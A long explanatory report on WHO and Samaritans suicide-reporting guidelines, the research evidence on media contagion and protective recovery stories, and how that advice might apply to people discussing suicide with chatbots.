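# Suicide safe-messaging guidelines applied to conversational AI

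## What the suicide-reporting guidelines say and whom they were written for

Media guidelines on suicide advise journalists and broadcasters on how to report a suicide without prompting further deaths. Health agencies and charities write them, with help from researchers, working journalists and people who have lived through a suicidal crisis. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, issues a guide for use in any country. Samaritans, a charity with trained listeners for people in distress, issues one for the press in the UK and Ireland. Both recommend safe messaging, which means communicating about suicide in ways meant to avoid prompting suicidal behaviour and to encourage people to seek help. Neither asks journalists to avoid the subject.

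The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) explains the two effects on which the advice rests, both named after fictional characters. The Werther effect, or suicide contagion, is a rise in suicides following media reports or portrayals of suicide. Werther, the hero of an eighteenth-century novel by Goethe, dies by suicide, and contemporaries linked the book to some imitative deaths. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or deaths following stories of people who came through a suicidal crisis. Papageno, in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, considers suicide until the people around him remind him of alternatives.

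Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from passing wishes to a formed plan. A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service on which trained people support someone in distress. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988, and in the UK, anyone can call Samaritans free on 116 123. Both lines are open 24 hours a day. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists services in other countries on its website.

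The guidelines were originally written for journalists, but people now also bring suicidal thoughts to conversational AI. Some use a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others use a companion chatbot, such as Character.AI or Replika, which simulates a friend, partner or character over a continuing relationship. We need to know what the guidelines advise before we can judge how much of that advice applies to these conversations.

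### How the guidelines developed

Samaritans has one of the oldest sets of suicide-reporting guidelines in the world. Lorna Fraser, who heads the charity's media advisory service, said in a 2024 article for British journalists that it launched them thirty years earlier. Her team has monitored British suicide reporting since 2012 and has found fewer headlines that mention a method and more stories that point readers to support.

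WHO followed in 2000 with a guide by Diego de Leo of Griffith University in Australia. Jane Pirkis of the University of Melbourne led a second version in 2008. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler of the Medical University of Vienna and Daniel Reidenberg of the American charity Suicide Awareness Voices of Education led the third, in 2017, and the fourth, in 2023. In the fourth, WHO mainly updated the material on stories of survival and recovery and on online, digital and social media. Pirkis and Niederkrotenthaler also ran several of the studies that WHO cites to support its advice, so the guidance and a good part of its evidence come from the same people, which is normal in a small field.

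The current British text is Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide*, dated June 2026. The guidelines are advisory. Samaritans says they are meant to reinforce the press's own codes of practice, some of which contain clauses on suicide, and that it does not want to limit press freedom. WHO has no power over newsrooms either, though some countries have written national guidelines into their professional codes.

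### WHO's fourteen recommendations

WHO sets out six dos and eight don'ts. In shortened form, with the main reason it gives for each, the dos are:

1. Give accurate information on where to find help. The story itself may leave a reader distressed or thinking of suicide.
2. Teach the facts about suicide and its prevention. Reports that repeat myths are more likely to lead to imitation, and readers of "myth versus fact" articles tend to remember the myth.
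3. Tell stories of people who coped with hardship or suicidal thoughts. Others in difficulty may take up the same ways of coping.
4. Take particular care with celebrity suicides. Coverage that glorifies the person can suggest that society honours the act.
5. Take care when interviewing bereaved people or those with experience of suicide. They may be in crisis themselves, and grief can distort recall.
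6. Recognise that the story may affect the journalists who cover it.

The don'ts are:

7. Don't make suicide the top story or repeat such stories unduly. Prominence and repetition raise the likelihood of further suicidal behaviour.
8. Don't describe the method. A vulnerable reader may imitate it.
9. Don't name the location or give details of it. Imitative acts have followed reports that did.
10. Don't use language that sensationalises, romanticises or normalises suicide, or that presents it as a solution to problems. Such language misinforms, and stigmatising words keep people from seeking help.
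11. Don't reduce a suicide to one cause. That is always inaccurate, and readers in similar circumstances may identify with the person who died.
12. Don't use sensational language in headlines. A headline exists to attract attention, so the word "suicide" itself should normally stay out of it.
13. Don't use photographs, footage, recordings or social media links from the scene. Vulnerable readers can recall such images later, during a crisis of their own.
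14. Don't report what a suicide note said. Its details can romanticise the death, encourage identification and distress the family.

Most of the don'ts either keep practical knowledge from someone who might use it or make it harder for a reader to see the dead person as a model. The rules on method, location and images serve the first purpose. The rules on notes and single causes, along with the advice on celebrities, serve the second. In its account of contagion, WHO likewise says that a story may promote suicidal behaviour or show how to carry it out. Prominence matters because it affects how many people see the story and how often.

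Few of these rules are absolute. WHO calls method information (any detail of how a suicide is or was carried out) its greatest area of concern, but it advises editors who decide to include some to mention it once, in the middle of the story and in the most general terms. On language, WHO prefers "died by suicide" to "committed suicide" because the older phrase implies a crime. It rejects "successful" and "unsuccessful" as descriptions of an attempt because they imply that death is the desired outcome.

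### What WHO asks of help-seeking information

Chatbot developers have most visibly adopted the first recommendation, by showing a message with a hotline number, but WHO asks for more than that.

Information about where to find help should stand at the end of a story or, better, at the beginning. It can point to suicide prevention centres, crisis lines (including lines for particular groups), health and welfare professionals, or self-help groups. It should name services that the community recognises as high quality and, where they exist, ones that are open at all hours. Where a country has none, the media can name international services that people can reach from there. Someone should check the contact details regularly. The list should be short, because a long one can overwhelm readers or leave them unsure which service to try, and news outlets are more likely to cut it from a brief report.

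WHO asks for the same information in stories about suicide attempts and coroners' hearings. It also asks reporters to say plainly that people who feel suicidal should seek help, explain how to get it, and encourage others to reach out to them. This advice assumes that the writer cannot know who is reading. A newspaper prints the information for everyone, in the hope that the few readers who need it will act on it on their own.

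### Where Samaritans goes further

The two guides agree on nearly everything. Samaritans summarizes its advice in ten points and then adds detail, much of it on situations that British reporters face, such as inquests. A coroner needs to hear details of how someone died that the public usually doesn't need.

Samaritans' guidelines add that journalists should avoid presenting suicidal behaviour as an understandable response to a crisis or adversity, because this can normalise suicide as an answer to distress. WHO gives a similar warning against making suicide look like a common reaction to life's circumstances, though calling suicide common is different from calling it understandable. A reporter can avoid both claims without much trouble, but someone who is listening to a person in pain and wants to sound sympathetic will find it much harder to avoid presenting suicide as understandable.

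Samaritans also tells reporters never to suggest that a death was quick, painless, inevitable or a solution to the person's problems. It warns that even a story of recovery can prompt imitation if it refers to a method or a place. It says young people are more susceptible to contagion than other age groups, and asks for restraint in the prominence, pictures and emotional language of stories about a young person's death. It suggests a warning at the top of a piece so that vulnerable readers can choose whether to read on. Its list of phrases to avoid includes "cry for help", which WHO does not discuss.

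### Whom the guidelines address

WHO says its guidelines are primarily for people who work directly in the media: journalists, news directors, editors, copy editors, photographers and videographers. It lists journalism schools next. The secondary audience is people who work in new media and anyone else who speaks publicly about suicide. WHO published a separate guide for film, television drama and the stage in 2019, although the core principles apply there too.

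WHO bases its approach on research into traditional media, meaning print, radio and television. It counts more than 100 studies of media reporting and suicide, chiefly from high-income countries. A review that both organisations use found that suicides rose by an average of 13% after coverage of a celebrity's death. WHO argues that the findings from traditional media can inform work on new media, but it describes research on the effects of online depictions as very limited and says it needs further studies before it can add a larger section on them.

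WHO's guidelines cover new media in an annex. Most of it adapts the newsroom rules, such as not linking to suicidal material, moderating comments and taking care with search-friendly headlines. The part closest to a chatbot's situation is a set of best practices for online technologies that WHO refers to, which suicide prevention organisations drew up with companies such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Its basic recommendations include a help centre, a policy on how to respond to users who may be suicidal, rules on involving the police, timely responses and information on where to refer people. WHO also mentions #chatsafe, Australian guidelines that help young people talk about suicide safely with one another. Both documents cover how to reply to a particular person, which the fourteen recommendations almost never do.

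Neither guide mentions chatbots or AI. The WHO guide dates from 2023, so its omission is unsurprising. The Samaritans edition is only six months old, but it is also written for newsrooms, and Samaritans (2026) gives its advice on chatbots on a separate page for the public.

Both organisations also discuss private conversation, in a different tone from their rules on coverage. WHO includes the idea that talking about suicide encourages it in a list of common myths, and says that talking openly can give a person other options or time to reconsider. Samaritans knows of no evidence that asking people whether they are OK makes them feel worse. Both organisations therefore distinguish between publishing a story about suicide and talking with someone who may be considering it. A developer who copied all the newsroom rules into a chatbot could easily lose that distinction.

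### How many people discuss suicide with chatbots

The most direct figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about one in 670, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

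NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI cites and arrived at about 1.35 million people a week. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, still gives more than 900 million users. The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's 2025 data, which NPR (2026) was still using when it returned to the subject in September and wrote of more than a million such users a week.

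The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI explains that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement change the result considerably, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some harmless conversations. These false positives raise the estimate. But the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. It leaves out people who mention passing thoughts of suicide or only hint at them, whom the guidelines are also meant to protect.

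In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate that people in the United States had roughly 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal ideation or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They started from ChatGPT's published user numbers, took the American share (about 18%), and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI platforms to cover other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of these users have such a conversation each week.

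The tripling reflects only growth in the number of users, because the calculation holds the share constant. It cannot show whether people have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. It also counts conversations, so one person may be counted many times. The weakest step is applying ChatGPT's share to every other system. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Companion chatbots may differ more. Mengesha and colleagues note that character platforms have far fewer users but are popular with teenagers, and this method cannot show how often suicide comes up on them.

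Definitions alone can change such numbers more than tenfold. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% contained any mental health content. Neither figure measures talk of suicide specifically, but the 23-fold gap is a good reason to check what a reported figure counts.

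HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reported on 1 December that, in a study of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once and 27% had done so in the previous month. Far less is known about whether people would turn to a chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety, who were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals. The sample is small, so this is a first indication at best. The study also measured what people intend to do, whereas OpenAI's figure is based on what they have already typed.

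## Evidence that media reports can raise suicide rates

The definition of the Werther effect covers only the order of events and the numbers: suicides rise after a report or portrayal. It leaves open whether the reports contributed to the rise, and most of the dispute is about that. People who cite the effect may also have any of three claims in mind:

- Reports of a celebrity's suicide raise the total number of suicides.
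- Reports that name a method raise the number of deaths by that method.
- Any reporting of suicide does harm.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, naming a method could change the method some people use without changing the number of suicides. Researchers have good evidence for the claims about celebrities and methods, but little for the claim about all reporting.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from ecological studies, which compare whole populations or periods without identifying which individuals were exposed. *Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, 2018) contrasts these with individual-level studies, which record both who saw a report and what happened to each person. Individual-level studies mostly measure suicidal thoughts, because researchers cannot ask people who have died what they had read.

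### Phillips and the front page

The American sociologist David Phillips named the effect in 1974. Until then, most researchers had followed Émile Durkheim, who argued in the 1890s that imitation was too rare to change a country's suicide rate. *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (Phillips, 1974) listed the suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967 and examined how many Americans died by suicide in the months concerned.

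Phillips calculated the expected number of suicides by averaging the counts for the same month in the year before and the year after. For a story that ran in November 1965, he averaged the 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and the 1,665 in November 1966 to get 1,652. There were 1,710 suicides nationally in November 1965, an excess of 58. This method removes the seasonal pattern and any steady trend. If a story broke after the 23rd, Phillips used the following month because he assumed that imitation lasts about two weeks.

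Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of the 33 months he examined and fell below it in the other seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of 26 or more rises would be about 1 in 1,500.

That count alone doesn't tie the rises to the publicity, so Phillips tested for other patterns that would be expected if the stories had an effect. When a story appeared in the first half of a month, 98% of the excess suicides over two months fell in that month, compared with 47% for later stories. The rise was larger the more days the *New York Daily News* kept the story on its front page. When a story ran in the American press but not in the London *Daily Mirror*, suicides rose more in the United States than in Britain. Phillips also considered whether grief for a public figure could explain the rises. If it could, suicides should also rise after a president dies, but they did so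 after only five of eight such deaths, which chance could easily produce.

With monthly figures, researchers can't rule out that suicides were already rising when the story broke. In *Imitative Suicides*, Bollen and Phillips addressed this problem by using daily data to study television news stories. They found that suicides increased after the stories but not before, and judged that the increase probably lasted no more than ten days.

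### The 2020 meta-analysis

The 13% rise that WHO and Samaritans cite comes from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The researchers searched six databases for studies that counted deaths by suicide before and after non-fictional media reports, with a follow-up of two months or less. They read 143 papers in full and kept 31. They excluded studies that reused the same data and studies of newly emerging methods, which start from very few deaths.

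They then rated each study on six sources of bias, such as failing to account for seasons and long-term trends, or choosing which of several results to report. A study's worst rating became its overall rating. The team had already discarded three studies because of severe flaws. Of the 31 that remained, 20 were at moderate risk of bias, 11 at serious risk and none at low risk. The main analyses included only the 20 at moderate risk, so they left out Phillips's 1974 study, which was at serious risk.

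The results are rate ratios, meaning the rate of an outcome in one period or group divided by the rate in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides after reports of a celebrity's suicide | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
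| Suicides by the method the celebrity used, where the media reported it | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| All suicides, for each additional report of any kind | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

Results vary widely among the studies behind the first two figures. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results goes beyond chance, was 83.5% for celebrity reports and 72.1% for suicides by the same method. Part of the variation is explained by who died. The pooled ratio was 1.17 for entertainers and 1.08 for other celebrities, but the studies of entertainers were mostly studies of one very famous person, so it's hard to tell whether profession mattered or only fame. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say that no single true effect exists. The 1.13 is an average over events as different as the deaths of a film star and a regional politician.

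The 13% estimate may also be too high. When researchers publish only striking results, small studies with weak effects go missing from the literature, and the team found this pattern among the celebrity studies (P = 0.01 on the standard test). The same test showed no clear sign of it for the method result. Three of the 14 celebrity studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and when the team kept only the best of the three, the ratio fell to 1.10. It was also 1.10 when they included the weaker studies again. An increase of 10% therefore looks like a safer estimate than 13%, and any unpublished null results would lower it further.

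### What 13% means for a country and for one reader

If a country would normally expect 1,000 deaths by suicide over four weeks, and the media then report a celebrity's suicide, a rate ratio of 1.13 implies 1,130 deaths, 130 more than expected. The interval of 1.08 to 1.18 implies 80 to 180 more. With a ratio of 1.10, the excess would be 100. The interval describes uncertainty about the average effect over many events, and the effect of any one event could fall well outside it.

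The 13% increase is a change in the national total, so it doesn't mean that a person who reads the story becomes 13% more likely to die by suicide. In a country of 60 million people, 130 extra deaths come to about one for every 460,000 inhabitants. The risk may have risen slightly for very many people, or steeply for a few who were already in crisis and not at all for anyone else. An ecological study can't distinguish between these possibilities because both would produce the same national total. The studies also don't record who saw the coverage, so they can't confirm that the people who died had read anything about the celebrity.

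### After Robin Williams's death

Robin Williams died by suicide in August 2014. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) used monthly US suicide figures from January 1999 to July 2014 to forecast the rest of the year, with a statistical model that accounted for seasonal variation and the trend. The model predicted 16,849 suicides from August to December, but 18,690 were recorded. The excess of 1,841 is about 11% of the expected number. The paper reports 9.85% because it divides by the observed number. As a check, the researchers forecast the same months of 2013, and the forecast matched the recorded figures.

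Suicides by the method that news outlets had reported rose by 32%, and suicides by all other methods together rose by 3%. If people had just switched methods, suicides by other methods should have fallen. The American figures therefore support the claim that media reports can raise the total number of suicides, as well as the claim that they can influence which method people use.

The monthly excess in suicides peaked at 17% in September and shrank to about 6% by December, as one would expect of a response to news. But suicides stayed near the top of the model's forecast range throughout 2015, long after the coverage had faded. A slower-acting cause may also have been raising American suicides, in which case it would account for part of the 1,841 excess suicides.

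Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, used the same kind of model and expected 1,949 suicides over the same five months. The actual number was 2,051, which is 5% higher but within the range of ordinary variation. They call their result an outlier because studies in the United States, Canada and Australia had all found increases of about 10%.

Far fewer people die by suicide in England and Wales than in the United States, so random variation matters more in the British figures. The British model's forecast for October 2014 ranged from 355 to 435 deaths, roughly 10% either side of the middle, while the American forecasts allowed about 5 or 6%. A true rise of a few per cent could easily have gone undetected in the British data, but the result does count against the idea that a rise of a tenth or more follows everywhere.

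Pitman and colleagues offer several explanations and find none of them convincing. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where one of his biggest films took $0.55 per head, compared with $0.84 in North America, but British obituaries described a lasting affection for him. British papers may have shown more restraint, but other journalists criticised them sharply at the time, and nobody had measured the coverage. Middle-aged men may have had better access to help. *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* (Carmichael and Whitley, 2019) examined reports in ten newspapers over 30 days. Pitman and colleagues summarise American adherence to the guidelines as moderate.

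*Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2024) models suicidal thoughts and behaviour as spreading from person to person, much as an infection does. The researchers fitted the model to the period after Williams's death and to June 2018, when the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain died by suicide within three days of each other. Both times the estimated rate of spread jumped and then subsided, and suicidal ideation in the population stayed elevated for a while. HealthDay's *Celebrity suicides appear to be contagious* (2024) described the 2014 jump as a thousandfold increase in the risk of suicidal thoughts. The figure makes more sense as the increase in the model's rate of spread, because the number of people having suicidal thoughts can't have risen a thousandfold.

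The 2018 episode adds a second case, in which calls to crisis lines rose about half as much. Still, a model that assumes contagion is better at estimating its size than at showing that it happened. The newest literature hasn't replaced the older evidence. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a hypothesis paper on other kinds of violence whose literature search runs to September 2026, calls suicide the best-established imitation effect and begins its argument with Phillips.

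### The case against the effect

The best-known figure that casts doubt on this link comes from *Suicide in the media* (2005), in which the American sociologist Steven Stack collected 419 findings from 55 studies of non-fictional stories. Only 36% of the findings showed an effect.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, including Stack, reply that this review had no clear rules for including studies, ignored study quality, mishandled duplicate data, and recorded each finding only as an increase or no increase. In such a tally, a study too small to detect a 10% rise counts as evidence of no rise. The 36% figure is also well above the roughly 5% that chance would normally produce, though selective publication could explain some of the gap. Stack himself used the variation in findings to examine when the effect appears, and found it more often in studies of celebrity suicides and less often where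 stories presented suicide in negative terms.

Counting whole studies makes the evidence look more consistent than counting individual findings does. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, sorted 98 research articles and found that 69 reported harm, 16 no effect, four a protective effect and nine a mixture. A study can count as reporting harm in this tally even if most of its comparisons found no effect. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, found that every study in their review with a clearly null result dated from before 1990. They warn that researchers may have stopped reporting such results.

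Some of those early null results came from careful work. In *Network television news stories about suicide*, Ronald Kessler and colleagues examined every suicide story on American network news from 1973 to 1984, a fuller record than earlier studies had used. They found no reliable link with suicides among adults, and found one among teenagers for only part of the period. In *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), Phillips and a colleague had already reported that 1,666 teenagers died by suicide in the weeks following 38 such broadcasts, against 1,555 expected. The rise was larger when more networks carried the story.

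Celebrity deaths do not reliably produce a rise either. *The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides*, a South Korean study, cites earlier work in which only three of 11 entertainers' deaths had a significant effect. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, still found a large average effect in South Korea, with 16.4% more suicides within a day of reports of celebrity suicides between 2005 and 2018. Very large increases after a few deaths may account for much of an average like that.

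The sceptics have shown that the effect is irregular and that early enthusiasts overstated it, but they haven't explained why suicides by a reported method rise so much more than suicides by other methods just after the report. A recession might raise suicides in general, but there is no reason to expect it to raise one method more than others in those same weeks.

### Is all reporting harmful?

The pooled figure for general reporting was 1.002 per additional report, or almost exactly no effect. It isn't directly comparable with the 1.13, which measures the effect of a whole event with all its coverage rather than one extra article. If the effect multiplied with each article, ten extra reports would give a ratio of about 1.02, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.08, so the data don't exclude a modest harm from a burst of coverage. Four of the five studies came from Taiwan and Hong Kong, and they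 combined all kinds of stories, including some that might help prevent suicide.

If routine newspaper reporting raises suicide rates, the rates should fall during newspaper strikes. The American psychiatrist Jerome Motto examined strikes in seven cities and found no significant change in suicides. A later study of his, which Sisask and Värnik include in their review, found a lower suicide rate among women during a newspaper blackout.

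Heavy coverage of suicides can apparently do harm even when the people who died were not famous. Gundlach and Stack, in *The Impact of Hyper Media Coverage on Suicide*, studied New York City between 1910 and 1920 and linked exceptionally heavy reporting on ordinary people's suicides in 1913–14 to 89 additional deaths. The increase appeared only once coverage passed a threshold.

A story's details seem to affect suicide rates more than its subject does. In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) classified 6,367 articles from the Toronto media market and tracked suicides in the city for four weeks after each. Deaths rose after the 2,882 articles that reported a celebrity's suicide or gave the method of someone else's. They barely changed after the 3,130 articles classified as neither harmful nor protective. Deaths fell after the small group of protective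 articles, a finding that belongs with the evidence on recovery stories. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because the analysis treats articles as independent even though those from the same week share the same deaths. Still, like the pooled result, it gives little reason to think that mentioning suicide is harmful in itself.

### Fictional portrayals

The evidence on fiction is thinner and less reliable. Phillips reported that suicides and fatal car crashes rose after suicide storylines in American soap operas. In *Impact of fictional television suicide stories on US fatalities*, Kessler and Horst Stipp reanalyzed the data and found that he had the wrong date for eight of the 13 storylines because he had relied on newspaper summaries. The effect disappeared when they used more precise methods.

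Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found 12 usable studies, six on deaths and six on attempts. The pooled rate ratio for deaths was 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27), but it came from only two studies, one American and one Canadian, both about young people after the release of the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. Members of the review team had led both. Adding the four weaker studies left the ratio at 1.18 but widened the interval to 1.00 to 1.40. The ratio for attempts was 1.33, with an interval of 0.84 to 2.09, which is consistent with anything from a fall to a doubling. The reviewers also found signs of publication bias. The review provides fair evidence that deaths rose among the young audience of one series, which showed a suicide explicitly and presented seeking help as futile,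 but little evidence about fiction in general.

### How a report might contribute to further deaths

Researchers propose three mechanisms, and more than one may operate at once.

Readers may **identify with the person who died** if they share that person's age, sex or situation, or may take an admired person as a model. The higher ratio for entertainers and Ha and Yang's finding that people responded more strongly to celebrities of their own sex both fit this explanation. Other data fit it badly. Most of the people in Phillips's front-page stories were little known before they died, and many had been in trouble with the law. In another South Korean study, *Age and sex subgroups vulnerable to copycat suicide*, a businessman's death had as large an effect as those of other celebrities, perhaps because the press covered it so heavily.

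The American figures for 2014 also look more like a general susceptibility of younger people than identification by age. Fink and colleagues suggest that the rise in suicides was greatest among people like Williams, a man of 63, but their table gives increases of about 9% among people over 60, 15% among those aged 30 to 44 and 21% among those aged 12 to 19, though the number of teenage suicides was small. The increases for men and women were similar, at about 11% and 10%.

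**Normalisation.** Repeated coverage may make suicide seem a common or acceptable way of dealing with trouble. Phillips found that more front-page days were associated with more deaths, which is consistent with this mechanism, as is the threshold in New York. But if repetition alone were enough, general reporting should show a clearer effect. No study here measured whether readers' attitudes changed before the deaths rose, so this mechanism has the weakest direct support.

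Someone already thinking of suicide may be more likely to consider a method that the news has just described, because it comes to mind more easily. The most directly relevant figures are the ratio of 1.30 and the American contrast between 32% and 3%. Imitation of an admired person would produce the same pattern, so these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Easier recall also can't explain the whole effect, because it accounts better for a change of method than for a rise in total suicides.

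A few studies of individuals establish that the people concerned had seen the coverage, which national figures do not. Sisask and Värnik describe research in Taiwan in which depressed patients reported more suicidal thoughts and attempts after heavy coverage of a celebrity's death, and people who had attempted suicide by the reported method said they identified with the celebrity. However, these accounts rely on survivors' recollections, which may be influenced by explanations in the news.

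## Evidence that recovery stories protect and that guidelines work

Leaving a harmful detail out of a story can at best keep the story from increasing suicides, which corresponds to a rate ratio of 1. The Papageno effect is a reduction in suicidal thoughts or deaths caused by stories of recovery, so a protective story should bring the ratio below 1.

When careful reporting keeps suicides from rising, the effect is hard to observe because that month looks like any other. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* and suggest that a protective effect may be easier to detect, for instance as a jump in calls to a crisis line. Even so, the early WHO guidelines focused on limiting harm, and later editions added explicit advice on recovery stories.

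### The study that named the effect

Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, collected 497 articles about suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. They coded each article for features that 15 sets of media guidelines either recommend or warn against. In the region where each article's newspaper reached more than 10% of the population, they compared the suicide rate in the week after publication with the rate in the second week before publication. They skipped the week in between because television might already have carried the story.

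Suicide rates tended to fall after the 26 articles about someone who had considered suicide but had not attempted it. The correlation was weak (−0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1), but it remained after adjustment for the newspaper, the month and other features of the article. The researchers also used a statistical method to sort the articles into four groups by their features. The suicide rate fell on average after only one group, which made up about 9% of the articles and consisted mostly of stories about people who mastered a crisis. It fell by 0.08 per 100,000, or less than one death a week in a region of a million people.

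The researchers tested more than 40 features, so chance alone should have produced about two "significant" results. The result for articles focused on suicidal thoughts (P = 0.001) is probably not one of them. A bigger problem is that suicide rates rose after the 28 articles that gave contact details for a support service, and after articles that quoted experts. Apart from the focus on suicidal thoughts, no feature that guidelines recommend was associated with a fall in suicide rates.

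Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that these articles often mixed helpful information with alarming claims, such as that the social problems behind suicide were getting worse. They may be right, and the correlation with contact details fell just short of significance after adjustment. But anyone who takes the first correlation as evidence of protection has to explain why the correlation with contact details isn't evidence that printing a helpline number does harm. Correlations this small are a good reason to run experiments, but they are weak evidence of either effect.

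By 2022, researchers had published four studies, including this one, that compared stories about suicidal thoughts with later deaths. Three found fewer suicides and one found no association. Hawley and colleagues also found that deaths in Toronto fell after protective articles.

### Trials of recovery stories

Most later studies have been randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign people to a recovery story or an unrelated story of similar length and style, then compare the groups' questionnaire answers. This removes most of the doubts about ecological studies, because the researchers know who saw the story and any earlier differences between the groups are due to chance.

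Suicide is too rare for the trials to use deaths as an outcome. At a rate of 15 per 100,000 a year, a trial with 2,350 participants would expect about one death every three years. All the trials below measure thoughts and intentions instead. A story that reduces suicidal thoughts may well prevent some deaths, but no trial has shown this.

*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled the original data on all 2,350 participants in eight trials, six from Austria and two from Australia. The main analysis included only people with some vulnerability to suicide and only stories in which someone described their own recovery.

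They report standardised mean differences, which are the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores. A negative value indicates a benefit when the outcome is suicidal ideation, and a positive value does when it is help-seeking.

| Analysis | Suicidal ideation (95% interval) | Help-seeking attitudes and intentions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
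| Vulnerable participants, personal stories | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04), six trials | 0.14 (−0.15 to 0.43), four trials |
| All participants, personal stories | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11), six trials | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35), four trials |
| Vulnerable participants, including stories told by peers or professionals | −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.01), eight trials | 0.04 (−0.16 to 0.25), six trials |

The main result, −0.22, is small and comes from 569 people. If scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of the people who saw a recovery story would score below the control group's average, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The other five intervals in the table all include zero, so the trials provide no clear evidence that recovery stories make people more willing to seek help.

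The review team registered a plan to report results by level of vulnerability, and only later decided to concentrate on vulnerable participants. The change is sensible because people with almost no suicidal thoughts have little room to improve, but the positive finding depends on it. Four of the eight trials also used a broad definition of "vulnerable" that included anyone in the upper half of the scores. Five of the trials measured ideation indirectly, by asking participants how important various reasons for living were to them. Members of the review team had run all eight trials, although outsiders rated the trials' quality.

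The evidence on how long the benefit lasts is limited. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe a benefit up to four weeks after exposure, but only one of the six trials behind the main result measured ideation that late. That trial tested a three-hour Australian television documentary about men and suicide, and found practically no difference in ideation among vulnerable men (−0.02, −0.33 to 0.29). The other five measured ideation immediately or after a week, so the pooled benefit comes from those shorter periods. The documentary did increase men's intentions to seek help, perhaps because its makers aimed to challenge the ideas about masculinity that keep men from asking for it.

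One of the pooled trials recruited people at much higher risk. Niederkrotenthaler and Till (2019), in *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, enrolled 266 adults who had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year. Some read an account by a woman who had called a crisis line and worked through her crisis with a counsellor, some read an interview with an expert, and the control group read an unrelated article. A week later, those who had read the woman's account had a slightly lower suicide risk score than the control group (a standardised difference of 0.18), and the benefit was greater among people who had attempted suicide. But only 47% of participants completed the follow-up. All three articles included contact details for the crisis line, so any benefit of the woman's account was in addition to any benefit of those details.

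### Psychiatric patients

The strongest reason not to assume that recovery stories are harmless for everyone comes from a hospital trial. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) recruited 172 patients in Vienna, nearly all of them inpatients, and excluded anyone at imminent risk of self-harm. Ninety-two patients read a two-page interview with someone who had prepared for suicide but called a crisis line instead and recovered. The other 80 read an article unrelated to mental health. To help patients identify with the person in the article, the researchers matched that person's gender to the patient's.

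The effect differed by diagnosis, and the difference was statistically clear both immediately after reading and a week later. Among the 99 patients with affective disorders, such as depression, suicidal ideation was 0.17 points lower than in the control group after a week (0.03 to 0.33). Among the 73 patients with other diagnoses, it was 0.24 points higher than in the control group immediately after reading (0.06 to 0.42). In their discussion, the researchers describe this increase as just short of statistical significance, but the interval they report excludes zero.

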